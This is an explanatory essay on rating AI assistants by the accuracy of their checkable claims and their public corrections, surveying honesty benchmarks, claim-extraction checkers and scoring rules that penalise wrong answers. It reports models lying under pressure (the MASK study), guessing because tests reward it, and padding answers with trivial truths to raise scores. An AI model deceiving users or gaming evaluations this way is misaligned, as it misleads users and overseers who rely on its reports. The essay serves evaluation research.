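# Rating AI assistants on checkable facts and on correcting their errors in public

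## What would be rated, and where the idea comes from

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask assistants about medicine, law, history and the news, and some of the answers are false. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. An assistant gives its answer to one person and often leaves no public record, unlike a newspaper, whose printed errors stay on file where anyone can point to them.

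One response is for an outside body to measure how often an assistant's checkable claims are true and how promptly its errors are corrected in public. The body would publish the results so that the assistant's reputation depends on its record.

### Why assistants state falsehoods, and why their answers change

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that its developer has trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word from the words before it. The developer usually trains the model further on people's ratings of its answers, then adds standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters and often a search tool. The assistant is all of these together, in the version running on a given day.

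A model trained to predict the next word learns to write what people write, and people write many false things. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from GPT-3, an old OpenAI model. GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans use 10 percent of their brains. It also answered that the nearest supermarket was at the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, which may be true in some American towns but is false in Oxford, where most of the authors worked. The same training made the model fluent, so its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. The training text is also a poor guide to when the model should say "I don't know", because people write that about gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the model's.

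Training on human ratings can make a model more truthful or less. It becomes more truthful if raters look up its claims and mark down false ones. But checking is slow, while judging whether an answer sounds good takes seconds, and a rater who doesn't check may reward a plausible falsehood.

Evans and colleagues doubted that building bigger models alone would fix this, though they called their argument speculative. Later evidence has been mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, larger models at first did worse and still larger ones then did better. Developers changed their training methods over the same years, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

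The same model can also give different answers to the same question. With search switched on, it can draw on pages it has just retrieved instead of its training. This helps with recent events, but accuracy then depends heavily on the quality of those pages. A different system prompt can make the answer shorter or more cautious, or make the model refuse. Metaxa and Engler also attribute differences to chance (models choose their words partly at random), unannounced updates, stored information about the user, and smaller versions of a model that run on phones.

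Their own project, AI Watchman, tests models every week with the same questions on hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. A week later the rate was back to normal. Metaxa and Engler say that such data cannot prove a cause, but for a rating, the cause matters less than the fact that the refusal rate changed. A score means little unless it comes with a date, a version and a note of whether search was on. A rater also cannot find out later what an assistant would have said on a past date if nobody saved its answers.

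### The proposal, step by step

Suppose a user asks about Mount Everest, and the assistant replies that it is the most beautiful mountain, that it is 8,849 metres high, and that climbers first reached the summit in 1952. The rater saves the reply, along with the assistant's version and settings, and then picks out the claims that public evidence can settle. These are the height and the year, but not the beauty. A grader, who may be a person or another model, checks both against sources and finds that the height is correct but the year is wrong, since the first ascent was in 1953.

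One of the two checkable claims is therefore false. The rater combines verdicts like this from thousands of replies into a score, and publishes it with enough of the underlying material for others to dispute it. The company then publicly acknowledges the error, gives the right year, and changes what it can to stop the assistant from repeating the mistake. Finally, the rater asks again in different words and at later dates. This last step has no real counterpart in newspaper corrections, which amend a sentence already printed. It is needed because an assistant composes a new sentence each time, so a fix that works for one phrasing may fail for another or vanish with the next update.

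### Accuracy and honesty

A rating of this kind measures accuracy, meaning whether what the assistant says is true. Accuracy is calculated as the share of all questions asked that the assistant answers correctly. It differs from honesty, which means saying only what one believes.

Evans and colleagues use a company spokesperson to illustrate the difference between saying something false and being dishonest. She tells the public something she believes, but colleagues elsewhere in the firm know it is false, so she has made an honest error. We can also imagine a second spokesperson who believes that a product failed its safety test but announces that it passed, to keep customers calm. If she had read the wrong file and the product did pass, her statement would be true, but she would still have been dishonest.

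The definitions in *Truthful AI* make the relation exact. For every statement S:

- a system is *truthful* if, whenever it states S, S is true;
- it is *honest* if, whenever it states S, it believes S;
- it is *undeluded* if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

Honesty and freedom from delusion together guarantee truthfulness, because each statement matches a belief and each belief matches the world. Truthfulness does not guarantee honesty, as the second spokesperson shows, but Evans and colleagues think it almost does for a system that is always truthful. This makes sense, because a liar is unlikely to be right by luck every time.

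Testing whether a model is honest requires finding out what it believes. Ren and colleagues use one prompt to pressure the model to state a falsehood, for instance by having it draft a press statement for someone whom the facts would embarrass. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, several times over, and if those answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They count a pressured statement that contradicts this belief as a lie. They tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Among the 27 models whose training they could compare, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate on the neutral questions (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). These models are long out of date, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The results still show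 that accuracy can rise while honesty falls. Ren and colleagues also object that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty.

Treating a steady neutral answer as a belief is a working definition, and a reader may reject it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

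The main reason to rate accuracy is that an outsider can check a fact, such as the year of an ascent, without a theory of machine belief. Evans and colleagues add a stranger reason. A system that training rewards both for passing honesty tests and for saying some useful falsehood can do both by coming to believe the falsehood, and a check on truth closes that loophole. But an accuracy score penalises honest mistakes and gives full marks to a liar whose statement happens to be true. The score also comes mostly from neutral questions, so an assistant could do well and still state falsehoods when a user's request gives it a reason to.

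### "Truthful AI" and the bodies that would judge

*Truthful AI* appeared in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and seven of its eight authors were at Oxford. It called for stricter standards for what AI systems say than for what people say. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive or proof of harm, both of which are hard to establish when the speaker is a program. The paper instead proposed a standard based on "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

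The second half of that definition needs a standard of comparison, and one they suggest is other AI systems. Suppose a sales program claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one band, UVB. The claim was negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have given a more truthful answer or said they did not know. The program's own capability is not considered, because otherwise a company could deploy a weak system and use its weakness as an excuse. A plain accuracy rating is cruder because it counts the false claim whether or not there was an excuse.

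Certifiers would apply the standard by testing a system before release, and adjudicators would apply it by ruling on particular statements after complaints. Certification faces the problem of changing answers, because it needs some guarantee that the system in use is the one that passed, and there is none if the maker keeps adjusting the assistant. The rating's closest precursor is a third possibility, which the paper covers in a short paragraph. Organisations would test systems already in use, try to get falsehoods out of them and publish what they find, much as consumer-protection bodies do with products.

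The correction step also has a forerunner. Evans and colleagues accept that no system will be free of error, and propose testing whether a system defends its errors. An evaluator would follow up a false answer with related questions and contrary evidence, and the system should then retract the answer. But nobody outside that conversation would learn of the retraction.

They worry most about the political objection that whoever certifies truth can use that power to censor, and that even an honest evaluator may entrench a mistaken consensus. They would have evaluators hear evidence from the developer, publish much of their reasoning and treat many verdicts as provisional. They would also let an AI system voice an unorthodox view if it is suitably tentative. These precautions are sensible, but a captured evaluator would not be willing to follow them.

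### Forethought's two sketches

*Design Sketches*, published in December 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, presents a more practical version of the idea. It describes five tools that might make it easier to tell what to trust, two of which are directly relevant to rating assistants.

The first, "reliability tracking", would rate people and organisations, such as politicians, chief executives, and pundits whose bold predictions nobody follows up. Software would compile a database of someone's public statements, then sample and date individual claims and sort them into facts, predictions and promises. A language model would check whether the facts agree with primary sources, whether the predictions came true, and whether the person kept the promises on time. Each kind of claim would get a separate reliability rating. Readers would see the ratings in their web browser, with a warning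 for the unreliable, and could inspect or adjust the method. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost anywhere from cents to hundreds of dollars, which is cheap even at the high end if many readers share the result.

Forethought offers brief answers to the obvious difficulties, which it calls best guesses. For vague claims, it suggests averaging over the plausible readings, with more weight on the likelier ones. *Truthful AI* had proposed much the same, using the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest in volume. If nine in ten listeners would take it to mean tallest, the claim scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9.

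For subjects where the truth is in dispute, users could name the sources they trust, or the tool could mark the claim as controversial. Letting users choose the sources seems to defeat the purpose of a public rating, because each assistant would have a separate record for every user and no common reputation could form. Marking the claim and leaving it out of the score looks safer, but the rating would then omit some of the questions people care about most.

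The third guess is about people gaming their scores. They may say only dull, safe things, or delete old statements that now look wrong, so Forethought would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes statements. Most of an assistant's answers disappear without anyone deleting them, so the rater has to save them. Like a person who says only safe things, an assistant can avoid errors by declining to answer.

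The second sketch, "epistemic virtue evals", does concern AI systems. ("Evals" are standardised tests of a model.) It describes an open set of tests with regularly published rankings that journalists could use. Several of the tests change one detail. To test for bias towards its own maker, the evaluator gives a model two scenarios that are identical except that the companies' names are swapped, and checks whether its judgement changes with the names. Changing the user's stated opinion in the same way tests for flattery. Other tests would score the model's stated probabilities against what turned out to be true, and penalise hedging that obscures what it is claiming. One, for a "pedantic mode", would check every claim that a careful reader could attribute to the model. Forethought would vary the methods from time to time to make it harder for developers to train models just to pass the tests.

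This second sketch gives little attention to factual accuracy, because Forethought thinks accuracy may become a solved problem as models improve. The rating of assistants takes its procedure from the first sketch and its subject from the second, and adds a score for correcting errors, which neither sketch has. All of this is design work, and although the paper says early prototypes of reliability tracking exist, it reports no trial in which a published record changed anyone's behaviour.

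### Measurement and influence

Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether anyone can measure such a record well when the product keeps changing and the graders make mistakes too. The second is whether the record would change what assistants say.

Forethought argues for answering yes to the second question, starting from the idea that a society can settle into either of two stable conditions. In the first, people expect honesty, so a suspected lie is worth investigating, which makes lying risky enough that most people avoid it. In the second, people expect little honesty, lies go unpunished and being honest brings no advantage. Making claims easier to check might move a society from the second condition towards the first. AI developers can also encourage honesty more directly, because they can train for whatever they can measure.

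The idea's proponents also have doubts about it. Evans and colleagues note that an AI system may not care about its social standing, so any penalty has to fall on the people who deploy it. They add that customers comparing products with many differences may not notice truthfulness at all. Forethought concedes that most people will never look up a league table and is counting on the journalists and experts who might. In a later piece, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought raises the opposite worry, that a mediocre tool that wins trust early could be very hard to displace. A rating that nobody consults wastes the rater's money, but a flawed one that every developer trains towards could make assistants worse.

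## Which claims can be checked, and how they are taken out of an answer

Before scoring an assistant's answers, someone has to decide which parts to score. Most answers contain sentences that are harder to sort than those in the Everest example, where the height and the year were plainly factual and the beauty was a matter of taste.

### What makes a claim verifiable

A claim is verifiable if it meets four conditions:

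- it states one definite thing;
- it is clear what time and place it applies to;
- public evidence exists that would settle it;
- competent checkers who saw that evidence would agree on the verdict.

Researchers use a similar definition. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state in enough detail for a reader to identify it. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version of their method, adds that reliable outside sources should be able to settle the claim. Song and colleagues also measured agreement, which is not part of either definition. They gave three people the same 50 claims and search results, and all three reached the same verdict on 82 percent of the claims.

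"Crime is rising" fails the test as it stands. The speaker could mean all crime or only violent crime, in one city or the whole country, since last year or since 2000. Police records can also rise while surveys of victims show a fall, because the records depend on how many victims go to the police. "Police in England and Wales recorded more robberies in 2024 than in 2023" would pass. But a rater should substitute the specific claim only if the rest of the answer shows which crimes and years the assistant meant, because otherwise the rater would be scoring a claim the assistant didn't make.

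The claim "Sixteen-year-olds can vote in council elections" can be checked only for a particular place and date. In 2024 it was true in Scotland and Wales but false in England and Northern Ireland, and the UK government has since said that it will lower the voting age everywhere. Assistants do make mistakes about such details. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sorts the errors that 22 public broadcasters found in more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. In one answer, ChatGPT stated that there had been only seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", when the figure was for the UK alone.

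"Studies show that coffee improves memory" is literally true if just a couple of studies found that result, and on most topics someone can find a couple. But most readers will take it to mean that the research as a whole points that way, and experts may disagree about that. In a milder case, the checkers in Song and colleagues' study couldn't settle a claim that "a systematic review" of sex differences in the effects of nicotine had appeared in a named journal in 2019, because the claim didn't identify the review.

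A forecast can be definite and still be impossible to check until its date arrives. The rater can store it and check it later, and because of this delay Forethought would score predictions separately. If the assistant is only reporting someone else's forecast, for example that a central bank expects 2 percent inflation next year, a grader can check immediately whether the bank said so.

True statements chosen to mislead are the hardest case, because each may meet all four conditions. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better, it replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but ChatGPT left out the source's explanation that only 29 of the 219 events had enough data for a finding, and that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. A reader of ChatGPT's answer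 would put the share at about 11 percent, but it was 86 percent among the events with enough data. Nobody can copy that false impression out of the answer and check it, because no sentence states it.

### True claims and supported claims

A claim can match its source and still be false, so a grader who only compares an answer with the page it cites can miss errors. In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot was asked what NATO does and answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It cited a 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC and reported the story accurately, but by 2025 Sweden had joined and NATO had 32 members.

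Conversely, a claim can be true but missing from the grader's source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked claims from model-written biographies first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Although the answers were the same, the switch lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length, and it changed their ranking.

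Most of the methods described below measure whether a text supports a claim, because a program can compare the two but has no direct access to the facts. This is reasonable as long as the rater chooses the evidence. If the assistant's own citations are the evidence, it can score well by faithfully repeating bad sources. Raters should therefore compare each claim with the best evidence available on the day of the answer, and assess the accuracy of the citations separately.

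### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Suppose an assistant writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She shared the Nobel Prize in physics in 1903 and won the chemistry prize in 1911, a richly deserved honour." A rater, or more often a language model working for the rater, would process it like this:

1. *Split the answer into single claims.* The second sentence contains one claim about 1903, one about 1911 and one about what Curie deserved.
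2. *Restore the missing context.* "She won the chemistry prize in 1911" means little alone, so it becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911". To do this, VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, has the model read up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one after it.
3. *Discard what cannot be checked.* "Richly deserved" goes, as would advice, fiction and opinion.
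4. *Retrieve evidence.* VeriScore enters each claim into Google as a search query and keeps up to ten results.
5. *Give a verdict.* The evidence supports a claim if it supports every part of it, and contradicts the claim if it contradicts any part. Otherwise the claim is unresolved.

Models seem to split answers into claims fairly accurately, at least on simple texts. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had taken from 15 answers. Only one claim misreported the answer, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But when Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two members of the team also read a sample of 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 weren't claims.

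The amount of text the third step removes depends heavily on the kind of writing. Song and colleagues found about 2.1 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.9 in answers to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, and 0.03 in short stories. The accuracy score of an assistant used mainly for advice might therefore be based on a small part of what it says, so the rater should publish how much text it discarded along with the score.

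### How the methods developed

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established the basic approach, which is to split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculate the share that a chosen source supports. Earlier researchers had often judged whole sentences, but Min and colleagues found that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

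Human checkers compared AI-written biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia. They found support for 58 percent of ChatGPT's claims and 71 percent of those from Perplexity, which searches the web. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic checker, whose scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly fit these assumptions, but much of what people ask assistants does not. FActScore also doesn't measure how much information an answer gives, so an assistant could get full marks by stating only one safe fact.

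In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE, which replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to clarify vague references and drop irrelevant claims. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE still extracted nearly everything for checking. From a text about Napoleon's house on St Helena, it extracted "Longwood House is a place" and then three overlapping claims about the house as a museum. Elsewhere it extracted "3.2 is a number". Its relevance step also removed some claims that could be checked.

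VeriScore, published later in 2024, was designed to extract only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues showed three people lists of claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE, and asked which list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They chose VeriScore's list in 93 percent of 360 judgements, although the comparison left out SAFE's relevance step. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the checking model.

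Much of the work since then concerns how finely to divide an answer into claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Dividing this into the smallest possible claims produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", which omits the date and the exclusion. But if the sentence is kept whole, a wrong year alone makes all of it count as wrong. TriQua keeps the core statement, attaches the date and the exclusion as labelled details, and scores each part, so an answer with the wrong year would lose one point in three. This makes errors easier to locate, but the partial credit is questionable. A population figure with the wrong year attached may be false, and a user who relies on it gets no benefit from the two parts that were right.

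*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where it can. It maps which people, places and things a sentence connects, and if the map is simple, it checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks the connections one by one and searches again for any that remain unclear. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained to handle the entire procedure, grouping related claims so that one search can cover several. It needs about 3 searches per answer, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE.

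These methods agree with people much more reliably on scores for whole answers than on verdicts about single statements. When Liu and colleagues compared whole-answer scores on 157 of the old ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with the human ones, and VeriScore's did almost as well. For single statements, Wang and colleagues report that ElementCheck had an average balanced accuracy of 70 percent with its best underlying model. This measure gives equal weight to supported and unsupported sentences, so guessing would score 50 percent.

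Zheng and colleagues tested several methods on answers in which people had labelled each claim. The middle column below shows macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims.

| Method | Combined score | Unsupported claims wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | 65 | 47% |
| SAFE (2024) | 62 | 66% |
| VeriScore (2024) | 61 | 50% |
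| VeriFastScore (2025) | 65 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search (2026) | 72 | 42% |
| EAVer (2026) | 74 | 36% |

The best method here still passed more than a third of the claims it should have rejected. Amatya and colleagues got a more favourable result for VeriScore. They tested it on 300 claims from a small model and versions of that model trained to be more factual. VeriScore matched the joint verdict of two human checkers 84 percent of the time, while the checkers had matched each other 78 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it mostly rejected claims it should have passed. The same tool can evidently pass too many claims in one set of answers and reject too many in another.

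The correlations can be high even though the verdicts on single claims are poor, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel when a program averages over a whole answer. An automatic method may therefore be good enough to compare assistants across thousands of answers, but it isn't good enough to accuse an assistant of a particular error, so a person should check the claim before anyone demands a public correction.

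### Combining accuracy with quantity

SAFE's more lasting contribution is a score called F1@K, which deals with the assistant that states one safe fact and stops. It combines precision, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports, with recall, the number of supported claims as a share of some target number K. If S is the number of supported claims and T the number checked, then:

- precision P = S / T
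- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

The last formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. If the target is 15 claims, an answer with a single true claim has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.07, which gives an F1 of 0.13.

For example, suppose an answer has 12 verifiable claims, and the evidence supports 9, contradicts 2 and leaves 1 unresolved. The rater sets the unresolved claim aside, so precision is 9/11, or 0.82. With K = 15, recall is 9/15, or 0.60, and F1 is 2 × 0.82 × 0.60 / (0.82 + 0.60), or 0.69.

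Rather than setting the unresolved claim aside, VeriScore would count it as unsupported, which would lower precision here to 0.75 and F1 to 0.67. The choice matters more when many claims are unresolved. When people checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 unresolved. Precision on that sample is 95 percent if the rater sets the unresolved claims aside and 55 percent if it counts them against the model. Setting them aside rewards an assistant for making claims too obscure to check, but counting them penalizes it for true claims that a search failed to confirm. A rater should at least publish the number of unresolved claims.

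K is also a choice. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models produce for that type of question, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could move F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers. In the example above, lowering K from 15 to 9 would raise F1 from 0.69 to 0.90. Liu and colleagues leave recall out of TriQua because they consider any choice of K subjective. A public rating probably needs some measure of quantity, but it would have to set K in advance for each type of question and not change it. Otherwise, an assistant's record could improve because a competitor started making fewer claims.

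### What claim-by-claim checking misses

F1@K penalizes answers that say too little, but it also rewards padding. Suppose the assistant in the example leaves its two false claims uncorrected and adds six trivial truths, such as that Paris is in France. Its answer now has 15 supported claims, so precision rises to 0.88, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.94.

Models sometimes pad their answers with claims that are true but irrelevant. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, each model that wrote at length did this in 36 to 46 percent of its biographies. Under one of the training methods they tested, the reward rose with the number of such claims, so that method encourages padding. Removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general questions. The true drop is probably smaller, since human checkers agreed with only 55 percent of the removals. All these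 models were versions of one small model from 2024, and current assistants may pad less. But the incentive to pad would be the same if developers started training towards a published score.

Another objection is that a sentence can be false even when each claim extracted from it is true. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Donald Trump's "tariff escalation caused a stock market crash in April 2025". The broadcaster's evaluator objected that the cause was the "reciprocal" tariffs announced on 2 April, not the escalation with Canada and Mexico. If an extractor splits the sentence into "Trump escalated tariffs" and "the stock market crashed in April 2025", the error disappears, because it was in the word "caused". Keeping the sentence whole solves this, but then the grader has to judge a causal claim, which is much harder than looking up a date. Errors that develop over several paragraphs are even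 harder to check, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence-based method covers them only partly.

When an answer omits a fact, there is no claim to extract and check. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot about the recovery of the sunken yacht *Bayesian*, the answer did not mention that a diver had died during the preparations almost a month earlier, which had delayed the work considerably. An assistant can also leave out a point of view, as Copilot did when it used an article about a radio debate and reported only one of the two sides.

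Opinions presented as fact cause a different problem. Copilot stated, for example, that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim that came from an interview with a Czech politician. An extractor that follows the rules will discard this as opinion, so the assistant is not penalized for presenting it as fact.

The toolkit lists 38 types of error. Checking claims one by one works well for most of the eight listed under accuracy, such as invented facts, outdated information and confused chronology. It can also catch invented or altered quotations if the extractor keeps the exact words and the speaker's name. But the largest group, with 14 types, concerns sources. Gemini, for instance, gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK links to NRK articles that had never existed. A sentence can be true while the link beside it is invented, and NRK pointed out that readers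 might think the broadcaster had quietly deleted the articles. The list also includes an overconfident tone and refusal to answer a legitimate question. A rating based only on extracted claims would need separate measures for sourcing, tone and refusals.

### Pedantic mode

Forethought's "pedantic mode" is the most direct way to deal with true statements that mislead. It checks every claim that a careful reader could attribute to an answer, whether stated or implied, and the model would lose marks for any statement that someone could read as false.

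In the climate example, a careful reader could conclude that climate change had intensified only about one extreme weather event in nine. Pedantic mode would list that conclusion, which the source would not support, and would also catch the tariff error, since any reader would attribute the causal claim to ChatGPT. It might catch some omissions too, because a user who asks how a recovery operation is going can reasonably take the answer to imply that nothing important has gone wrong.

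It is hard to decide what counts as a reasonable reading. An answer has no fixed number of implications, and two graders may draw different ones. This puts agreement among checkers, the last of the four conditions, at risk before anyone has looked at the evidence. Pedantic mode also conflicts with Forethought's suggestion of averaging over the plausible readings of a vague claim. "Everest is the biggest mountain" scored 0.9 that way, but in pedantic mode it would lose marks for its less likely reading.

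Strict scoring would also encourage assistants to qualify every statement. Forethought's separate penalty for hedging would discourage this, but somebody would have to decide how much weight each test gets. A rater could limit the arguments by having several people independently list what they took an answer to claim, then checking only the implications that most of them listed. That would cost far more than automatic extraction, so a rater could probably afford it only for a sample of answers.

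## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

After judging each of an assistant's claims, a rater still has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. This is easiest to study with short questions that have one correct answer, where the assistant can be right, be wrong or say it doesn't know. Most tests of this kind count only the right answers, which rewards guessing.

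### Why counting right answers rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. However unsure a student is, guessing is the better strategy, because the guess might be right and a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. A model asked for a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries if it names a random date, but will always score zero if it admits ignorance.

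OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, summarized it in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which shows the effect with two of the company's models. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o4-mini got 24 percent of the questions right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. The older model scored two percentage points higher on accuracy but made almost three times as many errors.

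Developers use test scores to choose between training methods and between versions of a model. If the tests reward guessing, models can keep guessing even after training meant to stop it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding hallucinations.

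They also explain why models have so much to guess about. Even if the training text contained no errors, a model would still get some facts wrong when they follow no pattern, such as a birthday that appears once in an obituary. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The result applies to a model that has only learned to predict text. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but its accuracy score may then fall.

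### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns 0. If an assistant has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds a threshold t, the tester sets t = L / (1 + L), which gives a penalty of L = t / (1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75 percent as 2.) Some exams for people already work this way, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges, and the American SAT did in earlier years.

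The right threshold depends on what happens to someone who believes the answer. If a right answer has benefit B and a wrong one does harm H, the same algebra gives a threshold of H / (H + B). In a pub quiz, a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so the threshold is zero and the assistant should always guess. Someone merely curious about a film's release year might consider a false belief about as bad as a true one is good, which gives 50 percent. But if a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a small child, a wrong dose could easily be 99 times as bad as a right one is good. The threshold is then 99 percent, and below that the assistant should tell the parent to read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist.

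Even the dose example is too simple. A dose that is 5 percent too high is much less dangerous than one that is ten times too high. The formula also assumes that not answering does no harm, which may be false if the parent has no leaflet and no pharmacist nearby. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to match every penalty to real harm, because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user.

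High penalties also make scores unreliable. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 dose questions and is right 99 percent of the time. With a penalty of 99, each error takes 100 points off its total. If totals are rescaled so that a perfect assistant scores 100, chance alone would typically move this assistant's score by about 30 points in either direction. A rater could still measure dangerous errors, but would need a very large number of questions.

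For a general rating, it seems better to publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can apply their own penalty for wrong answers. In the OpenAI example, o4-mini scores higher only if that penalty is below about 0.04 points, which is lower than almost anyone looking for a fact would set it.

### Telling the model the penalty

In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose that each test question should state its scoring rules, which they call an "open rubric". A model could then guess when a wrong answer loses no points and hold back when it loses many, as students do.

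The researchers tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. Without a stated rubric, this lowered the accuracy of all four models (GPT-5's fell from 49 to 42 percent), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But when the researchers deducted a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 28 out of 100, and the other three models also improved.

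Stating the rubric also changed the models' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37 percent right when given no instructions and 46 percent when told to make its best guess, so part of its apparent ignorance was reluctance to guess. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models abstained more often but still scored below zero without the double-checking method, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. They were overconfident on these questions, though SimpleQA is designed to be hard.

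Kalai and colleagues accept the objection that users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. An assistant could respond perfectly to a penalty for wrong answers that is stated in a test and still guess freely in ordinary use. Public raters should therefore word their questions the way users do and tell developers the penalty in advance, without stating it in each question. Questions that state the penalty would still be a useful additional test of whether an assistant can adjust its caution when asked.

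### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, runs a test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so it became a question about a 2020 Privy Council case. The designers also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough.

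The test is closed-book, so the model can't search the web or consult documents. It is instructed to give only the answer, and that admitting it doesn't know is better than being wrong. It isn't told the size of the penalty, so it can't work out how confident it needs to be before answering. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct if the question asked for one decimal place and the reference answer is 24.8.

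If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and 5 partially right, and declines the other 25. Its accuracy is 50 percent and its net score is 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40 percent, because the denominator contains only the questions it didn't get right. Readers can easily mistake this for the share of its answers that are false, which is 20/75, or 27 percent.

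The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose the model in the example learns the answers to 20 of the 25 questions it used to decline, and makes the same 20 errors as before. It is now more useful and no less truthful, but its hallucination rate has risen from 40 to 67 percent.

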